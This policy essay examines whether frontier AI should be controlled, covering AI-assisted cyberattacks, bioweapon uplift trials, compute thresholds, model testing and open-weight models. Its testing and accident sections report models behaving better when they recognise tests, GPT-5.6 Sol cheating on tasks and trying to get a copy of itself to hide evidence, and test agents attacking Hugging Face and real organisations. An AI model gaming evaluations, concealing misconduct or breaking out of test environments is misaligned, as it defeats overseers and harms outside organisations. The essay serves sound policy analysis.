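In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few of the most important decisions. With that much help, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets if the AI's work was as good as their own. That seems doubtful, because only a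 small number of the intrusions succeeded and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the findings Claude reported were false.

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had understated how much of the work people did, and some suspected marketing. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell of the security firm Sophos says the attackers appeared to have used existing tools, with an AI agent replacing the person who would normally run them. Defenders therefore faced no new tools, but they had less time to notice the attack. Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, though its report also showed that its safeguards had failed. Mitchell's reading fits Anthropic's account fairly well, since both describe AI saving the attackers a lot of labour.

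The public evidence on governments therefore suggests that AI has made it easier for attackers to do what they could already do. It doesn't show attackers finding large numbers of unknown flaws and using them before anyone can make repairs, which is what people most feared from Mythos. Software makers are finding more flaws. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on which much of the internet runs, fixed more than a thousand in a single month. But in early November, experts had not yet observed a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The attacks behind the increase since September mostly used leaked passwords, badly configured systems and similar weaknesses.

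A rule that delayed the next frontier model, such as a successor to Mythos, would do little to prevent the kinds of low-cost attacks seen recently. The NCSC attributes their low cost largely to the attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have also been retraining open-source models for their own needs.

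David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because systems that defend a network on their own aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

### How one break-in can spread through the banks

Hackers have also used AI to attack banks. In October 2026 CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). As with the attacks on governments, this is evidence that the attacker used AI, but it doesn't show whether the attacker could have succeeded without it.

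Regulators worry more about an attack on one company that disrupts many others. Banks buy much of their software from the same suppliers and depend on shared systems to pay one another. In July 2024, without needing advanced AI, criminals attacked C-Edge Technologies, which provided banking technology to small banks across India. The organisation that runs India's retail payment systems cut C-Edge off to protect everyone else, and for a time customers of nearly 300 banks couldn't use those systems. These banks handled only about 0.5 per cent of the country's payments, so the disruption had little effect on the wider economy.

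A shared supplier can make a disaster more likely even if it doesn't increase the average number of banks that suffer a break-in. Suppose 40 banks each run their own software, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious break-in during a year. On average two of them will suffer one, and the chance that all 40 do is practically zero. If all 40 instead use a single supplier with the same 5 per cent chance, the average is still two banks a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 40 are hit at once. Customers can use other banks when two are out of action, but if all 40 are, a whole region may be unable to pay wages.

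A frontier model could matter more here than the cheap programs behind the recent increase. The supplier of 40 banks has probably fixed its obvious faults, so an attacker may need to find a flaw that nobody knows about. Mythos is good at finding such flaws, but the supplier could use it too, and there is no public case of an attacker using a frontier model to disrupt a national banking system.

Lost confidence is the other way trouble spreads. A bank lends out most of the money customers deposit, so one with $10 billion in deposits might have only $1.5 billion it can pay out today. If customers holding a fifth of the deposits ask for their money, the bank owes them $2 billion and can't pay, even if all its loans are sound. Customers who understand this have a reason to withdraw first. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, mainly because they had heard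 about its losses.

A cyberattack could start a run like this, especially if customers can't log in and don't know whether their money is still there. But banks often survive long outages. In April 2018, a botched move to a new computer system locked up to 1.9 million customers of the British bank TSB out of their accounts, some of them for weeks. About 80,000 customers left that year, but there was no run. Deposit insurance protected most people's savings, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. An attacker who wanted a panic would probably have to destroy or alter account records so that the bank couldn't determine what it owed.

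Being able to restore records quickly is very important, and European supervisors have concentrated on it. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the two central banks think AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI, whether AI agents help defend their networks, and whether they can control systems that increasingly act on their own. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

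In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 countries, listed cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers among the main AI-related risks to finance. Its chair warned about AI again in a letter in August 2026. That September, a group of state attorneys general told Congress that AI threatened the financial system. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), the attorneys general wanted action on AI agents, which federal banking agencies had left out of their guidance that year.

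A senior executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues in October that major damage to banks and markets could come within six months. People who run or supervise banks know how the systems connect, so their warnings deserve attention, but the warnings are still forecasts. Evidence from actual attacks shows that AI makes it easier to break into a bank, but not that it has given anyone a new ability to bring down the financial system.

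### From office computers to the power supply

A power company keeps its email, bills and staff records on an office network, and uses separate control systems to switch power lines on and off and to start and stop generators. Companies try to keep the two apart, so an attacker who can read the chief executive's email would still have to get into the control systems and learn how that company's equipment works before he could turn off a city's lights. Engineers also install devices that automatically disconnect equipment before it is damaged, and they can often override a computer by hand.

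Russian military hackers caused the best-known cyberattack blackouts, both in Ukraine. In December 2015, after months inside the networks of three regional power companies, they cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A year later, hackers used software designed for grid equipment to black out part of Kyiv for about an hour. These attacks took a state-backed team, specialist knowledge and long preparation to cause blackouts that lasted at most about six hours.

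Even access to equipment at a power plant doesn't guarantee a blackout. In December 2025 attackers got into systems at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the farms went on producing electricity.

However, an attacker can sometimes stop a physical service without controlling any machinery. In May 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut down the pipeline because it didn't know how far the attackers had got, and some petrol stations ran out of fuel. The DWP made a similar decision when it took its services offline. If AI makes office networks easier to attack, essential services could therefore be interrupted more often, even if AI never becomes able to operate a power station.

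Hackers can also reach some physical equipment much more easily than a grid. Pylas reports that in the autumn of 2026 a number of British meat suppliers found that their fridges had warmed up overnight, after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe. The shared software let the hackers affect many companies' equipment at once. Pylas doesn't mention AI in his account.

The best evidence that AI could shorten an attack on a power grid is Mythos Preview's performance in the Cooling Tower exercise. In three of ten attempts, the model got through a simplified industrial network on its own, work that used to require specialists. But the exercise had seven steps, the testers supplied the initial access, and nobody was defending the network. A real power company has equipment from several decades and many manufacturers, some of it poorly documented. An AI model could help an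 attacker understand old manuals, but the attacker would also need to know how the company had connected its equipment.

The NCSC is worried about old equipment. Many energy systems were not designed to be connected to the internet, and they may be hard to repair without interrupting the supply. The agency's head, Richard Horne, said in a speech that it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure (ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*). In November the agency forecast that, by the same year, AI-powered malware would very probably feature in an attack on that infrastructure with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Neither forecast is specifically about a blackout, and most kinds of critical infrastructure have nothing to do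 with electricity.

Hostile states are behind about three-quarters of the attacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which reports a speech by Horne. These states already employ skilled hackers, so AI would mostly let them prepare more attacks at once. A criminal gang without specialists would gain more from a model that could do the specialists' work. The tests suggest this could happen. But the published record of real attacks on power grids doesn't yet show that AI has given attackers new abilities or let them carry out familiar attacks with fewer resources.

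### Biological weapons

Some models answer difficult questions about viruses as well as trained scientists do, which is one reason legislators have included biological weapons in nearly every bill on frontier AI. But growing and handling a virus also takes practical skill, and a person can follow written instructions correctly and still fail. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed.

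Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for this lack of skill. They randomly gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the work needed to produce a virus.

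In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the group with only the internet. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to about 13 per cent, the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

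The participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial doesn't show that mid-2025 models gave novices a new ability or clearly made it easier for them to do what they already could, though it gives some reason to suspect a modest benefit.

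The result is weaker evidence about people who already have some training. They can judge whether a model's advice makes sense, and they may need help with only one or two steps. The FBI concluded that an experienced scientist at a US Army laboratory carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. A trial of experienced biologists would be a better test of this danger, but researchers would have to be careful not to teach the participants something dangerous.

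Developers have become less confident that their models are harmless here. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make such a weapon. When it released the stronger Opus 4.5 that November, it judged that the model hadn't reached the next danger level, which covers help to more capable groups, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out. Anthropic sells these models and also campaigns for regulation, so it has reasons both to understate and to overstate the danger. Its judgements rest largely on written tests and experts' opinions, which can't show whether a person would succeed in a laboratory.

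Another trial like Hong's could show that, but only for the models its participants used. The results of the 2025 trial appeared in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, and by then the leading developers had all released stronger models.

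## Whether regulators can recognise a dangerous model in time

A regulator can't wait as long for an answer as Hong and colleagues did. It needs a test that tells dangerous models from the rest and a rule for choosing which models to examine. Legislators have mostly based that rule on training compute.

### The compute calculation

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

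training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so for these models engineers count only the parameters in use, called active parameters.

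For a model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is just above the threshold of 10²⁶ in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer can work this out before it rents a single chip. Only a few companies can afford training runs of this size, and each does one or two a year, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, so the rule leaves almost everyone else alone.

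But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency triples in a year, a newcomer can then match this model with a third of the computing, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶. The new model is just as good at finding software flaws, but it falls below the threshold, so the state laws don't apply.

Threefold is the low end of current estimates, which range from 3 to 60 times a year according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The compute needed to match the example model would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over two years at the lower rate, and in about seven months at the higher one. Legislators therefore don't know whether they have years or only months to revise a threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new vote of the full Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).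 California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

To keep up with threefold progress, a legislature would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ within two years. A run of that size might cost only $14 million at the chip rents assumed earlier, so the law would then cover many companies far from the frontier. If the legislature leaves the threshold at 10²⁶, the law will cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional and still miss some that are as capable as those it was written for.

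How much the missed models matter depends on the kind of danger they pose. A model's ability to find software flaws may do less harm two years later if defenders have used the time to fix the flaws. Help with making a pathogen probably stays dangerous for much longer.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: retraining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and using more computing each time a model answers a question. Retraining typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A law can close part of this loophole by counting all the training a model has ever had, but that total still wouldn't include the computing a customer pays for later.

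In 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere had an interest in light regulation, but most supporters of thresholds accept part of her criticism. *Beyond Training* proposes keeping compute as a way to find models worth examining, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats it as a first filter that a law shouldn't use alone.

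### Revenue, spending and ability

A law can also select companies by revenue or research spending, or select models by what they can do.

| Threshold | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they start | Efficient models, and models that someone has cheaply retrained | Train below the threshold and improve the model afterwards |
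| Revenue | Companies that can afford to comply | Well-funded newcomers, and laboratories that keep their models for themselves | Put the model in a separate company with few sales |
| Research spending | Companies likely to build a frontier model soon, even if they sell nothing | Small teams that copy or steal a strong model | Shift spending to a partner or record it under another heading |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models, however their developers made them | Abilities that nobody tests for, and models still in training | Test half-heartedly, or submit a weaker version |

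*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers thresholds based on developer size generally undesirable, but Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research, because much of the danger comes from how a company guards its weights and uses its models internally, not from the properties of one model.

Their argument fits the events of 2026 well, since a company's poor security can endanger outsiders whichever model it is running. Revenue is harder to defend as a measure of danger. A thief can do as much harm with weights from a company that earns $10 million as with the same weights from one that earns $10 billion, though it is reasonable to spare a small company the cost of a yearly audit. A sensible law could use compute or research spending to decide which companies have to deal with the regulator,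 and test results to decide what happens next.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that falls between compute and a test of particular skills. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. A lower score is better. OpenAI usually gives the logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki says a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens.

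Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, the model's score improves even though the compute doesn't rise, so the developer can't use that efficiency to stay under the limit. However, the score doesn't reflect what a model gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Pachocki himself acknowledges this, according to Mint's *Explained*. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

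Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different texts. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models only because it used OpenAI's test text and divided it into tokens the same way. Nobody knows at what score a dangerous ability will appear. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki found abilities had appeared at levels that weren't obvious in advance.

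The proposal isn't yet a rule. Reuters found that it doesn't specify what developers must achieve before they pass a limit, how anyone would measure it or who would check, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added that the first requirement should concern monitorability, roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing. OpenAI would benefit from a limit that also held back its competitors, but it gave up some advantage over them by publishing its scores, which gave them useful information.

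### Why a failed attempt proves little

When a model breaks into a simulated bank, testers know that it can, but they learn much less when it fails, because they may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or stopped too early. A customer may also later retrain the model or connect it to better software, which could enable it to succeed.

The number of attempts also affects whether testers see a dangerous ability. If a model succeeds at some dangerous task once in a thousand attempts, testers who try 100 times have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only failures (0.999¹⁰⁰). An attacker who tries 3,000 times has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Testers can narrow the gap by running more attempts, but they can't try every task or foresee every tool an attacker might use.

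The problem gets worse if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals that seemed to show Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Some of its good behaviour had therefore probably depended on recognising that it was being tested. Kanchwala reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated.

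Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only the result can miss serious mistakes, even in a simple task. Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the article, says an agent may book a flight correctly but make a huge mistake along the way. Reading every step would catch this, but an agent may take thousands of them.

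### Eleven hours or 270

A test in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the testers' choices. METR tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using more than 100 software tasks. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need for the task, not how long the model can run.

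GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. It sometimes obtained information about the expected answer that the task was meant to hide. METR (2026) normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks). When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

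METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other test results OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and couldn't fully automate AI research. This was a reasonable judgement, but a company could challenge it in court much more easily than a test score.

Under a hypothetical law requiring extra precautions above 40 hours, the model would be exempt if testers counted cheating as failure, but covered if they left the cheating out. Counting it as failure makes sense for judging whether the model can do honest programming work. But a model that gets at information it isn't supposed to see has shown a skill relevant to break-ins.

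A result like this would make it hard for an official to justify a stop order and equally hard for a developer to earn a licence.

METR found some reassurance in the cheating, because OpenAI had noticed the model misbehaving in its own work, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and had told METR about it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. An ordinary test before release can't determine whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, since the testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

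METR's reassurance looked weaker a few weeks later. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. A regulator that relied on such tests would need a legal right to publish the results, with an exception for technical secrets.

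### Accidents before release

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking skill. METR found in an investigation published in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Meta has also disclosed an intrusion.

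A check at release would not have prevented any of this. It would also have missed an incident in September, when an OpenAI model in training got limited access to the internet.

Release is still a sensible time to check for misuse. Unless someone steals the weights, a criminal can't use a model before its developer gives other people access.

Officials can't tell whether a model is dangerous without testing it, and to prevent accidents like these they would have to test earlier. But the incidents of 2026 show that testing can itself be dangerous. A law that required more tests of hacking skill would also create more chances for a model to escape, and a government laboratory could make the same mistakes as OpenAI. This is another reason to start with security rules, such as keeping test systems off the live internet.

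People who otherwise distrust regulation can accept such rules. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and would mostly rely on existing laws. But he finds security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals, and he would also require companies to monitor agents for unauthorised activity and report serious incidents involving internal models.

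A new model could also be checked before a company uses it for its own research. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, in his essay of 30 November, proposed that companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and that regulators be able to block either step. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop more powerful ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for now, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company has also moved the start of its next big training run from November to January.

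Competition explains the difference between 14 and 90 days. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. This supports Amodei's case for a law, but he is also asking a lot of competitors. For a company that trains a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would take up three-quarters of the cycle.

Lorica thinks short delays for safety testing are a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals to require companies to offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research, because customers wouldn't give the model the tools and access that make internal use risky. A test for internal use needs to resemble a company's research systems, and few people outside the companies know what those look like.

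### Who would do the testing

The main American testing body, CAISI, gets $10 million a year from Congress. A loan raises this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer may be sympathetic to a bigger agency because its main funder also pays for work on AI safety, but the Associated Press also reports the $10 million figure.

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's total funding and more than three times its staff. The difference shows in the safety documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI does employ respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But it has no permanent director, and it stopped publishing its assessments in June.

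If CAISI spent its entire $10 million on the 30 or so models projected to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, it would have about $330,000 for each, perhaps enough to pay one experienced engineer at a leading AI company for a year. That engineer would also have to examine every important update to the model.

Congress has moved slowly on this. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would give the agency $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that he thinks the agency will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the same hearing, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that people who can test these models could easily earn more in private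 companies. He hopes to recruit them for limited periods. That would help, but many of the agency's officials would then expect to return to the industry.

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a developer to hand over a model or to fix what the testers find. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI models, has both powers. The Commission said in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. The Office's starting budget in 2024 was €46.5 million, which also covered more than testing. The Office can hire outside experts, but they will be hard to find if they must know frontier models well and have no ties to the companies.

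The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has the least money for testing, while Britain has the experience but has to rely on the companies' cooperation. It would make sense to pool their efforts, with the British body running tests and American and European officials able to act on the results. The American and British bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, have already agreed to share research and testing. But an official who blocked a model based on foreign tests would still need staff able to defend the results in court.

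Private testers could help regulators recognise dangerous models. Anthropic already gives METR's researchers access similar to that of its own employees, but the Associated Press notes that companies can limit such access or stop using a tester altogether. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested how products fail for more than a century, to avoid the conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had before the financial crisis. However, an AI model can change after it is tested, whereas the products Underwriters Laboratories tested stayed the same between the laboratory and the shop.

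### Medicines and aircraft began with poor tests too

Supporters of control can reply that regulators have rarely had good tests at the start. After a 1962 law required proof that medicines worked, the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products already on sale and found about a third of them ineffective. Its earlier safety checks had still kept some dangerous drugs off the market.

Aircraft are a closer parallel, because a test made an unsafe one look safe. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 after its maker had repeatedly pressurised a section of the cabin to see whether the metal would crack. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators then put a whole aircraft in a water tank and simulated repeated flights until the cabin split. They found that the original section had lasted so long in the maker's tests partly because an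 earlier test at higher pressure had accidentally strengthened it. Better fatigue tests followed, and flying became much safer.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws a similar lesson from building codes, which became strict through trial and error without stopping anyone from building houses. It also argues that society has only a fraction of the time to settle the rules for AI that it took to settle those for seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, and most Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them in 1984.

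These histories are a good reason not to wait for perfect tests, but regulators in those fields had two advantages. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better, which a Comet's cabin could not do in the water tank. The Comet investigators' findings also stayed useful for years because later aircraft also had pressurised metal cabins, while what testers learn about one AI model may not hold for the next.

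The early regulators also learned from failures and could stop them from being repeated. Britain grounded the Comet airliner, and the FDA can order a medicine off the market. A developer can likewise switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, so an imperfect test may be good enough for a cautious, limited release. The same test is a much weaker basis for letting a developer publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

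## Whether controls would hold against open-weight models and foreign developers

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to improve at finding software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks and then let anyone download them. No American licence or stop order could have prevented this. Opponents of control conclude that such rules are futile, because attackers will use whichever good model is free while American defenders wait for permission.

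Whether they are right depends on how long other developers take to match a restricted model, and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### Four to eight months

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The same month, CAISI (2026) put one leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

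Hacking ability matters more for misuse. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. So the gap narrowed after 2025, but the latest figure doesn't show that it is still closing.

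These estimates could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost half. But AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have made them look slightly weaker than they are.

An average also hides how uneven the models' abilities are. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported on a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company. Kimi K3 took over the 32-step imitation company network in one of ten attempts, so it could already attack a small, weakly defended network. But when asked for working attacks on flaws in a web browser's software, it reached the most serious level in none of 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in about 20.

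Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a browser test, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Not long before, Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep had said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack. Anthropic ran the comparison. It competes with Z.ai, so it had little commercial reason to present a free rival as nearly as good as its own restricted model. It did have a political reason, since it campaigns for rules on dangerous models.

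Open models are also cheap to run. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays a WIRED report on tests by the evaluation company Vals. In two simulated break-ins, a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

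### What defenders can repair in that time

If a government restricts closed models and does nothing about open ones, attackers will probably have a similar model within four to eight months. Keeping the restriction longer than that would mostly hurt the closed models' legitimate customers. The policy's benefit is therefore roughly limited to the repairs defenders make before the open model arrives.

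The best evidence on those repairs comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American participants with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The increase was only about 40 per cent compared with large firms outside China, according to a summary that Mediafax reproduced.

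The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent. The share fell because firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws, while the number exploited didn't change. This suggests that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, which had been a reasonable fear.

A software maker can fix many flaws in a few months. One release of the Firefox browser included fixes for 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Flaws that attackers are already using go unfixed for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to research that Mosk cites. The mean is much higher because a few fixes take very long.

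But a fix protects nobody until users install it, and Mosk couldn't observe when they did. In 2024 the telecoms company Verizon reported that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were known to be using. They then slowed down, and about 8 per cent of the flaws were still open after a year. At their earlier pace, 22 per cent would have remained after four months and 7 per cent after seven.

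The WannaCry worm of May 2017 shows how harmful that delay can be. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but the worm still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A four-month head start would have helped those hospitals only if someone had used it to update their computers.

AI makes this delay more dangerous, because a published fix can reveal where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on Firefox flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

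The imaginary hospital described earlier needs 200 days to repair a flaw. If it gets Mythos on the first day and attackers get an equivalent four months later, it is exposed for about 80 days. If attackers get one after seven months, the hospital finishes the repair in time. But real hospitals rarely get a model on the first day. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, less than three months before Z.ai was due to publish its weights.

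A few months' delay helps much less against biological weapons, which no software update can stop. The delay AISI measured may not apply to them either, since AISI tested only hacking. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with.

### Four ways an ability spreads

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way around controls. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Better safeguards would give only limited protection, because a user who has the weights can alter them. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers made a version of the model that refused less and still did most of its normal tasks.

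A government could still ask publishers to wait before releasing a model. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the companies' best models for finding attacks, with no date when that requirement ends. Two weeks is longer than the median nine days a software maker needs to produce an urgent fix, but much shorter than the 55 days users take to install half of those fixes. A legal minimum of two or three months for models that score highly on hacking tests would fit these repair times better. Publishers would lose some early customers, but defenders could still use the model under supervision during the wait.

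Publishers could also leave dangerous material out of the training text. In 2025 researchers at UK AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI removed text about biological threats before training some small models, which were then much harder to retrain on that subject. The method is less promising for hacking, because good programmers need much of the same knowledge as hackers.

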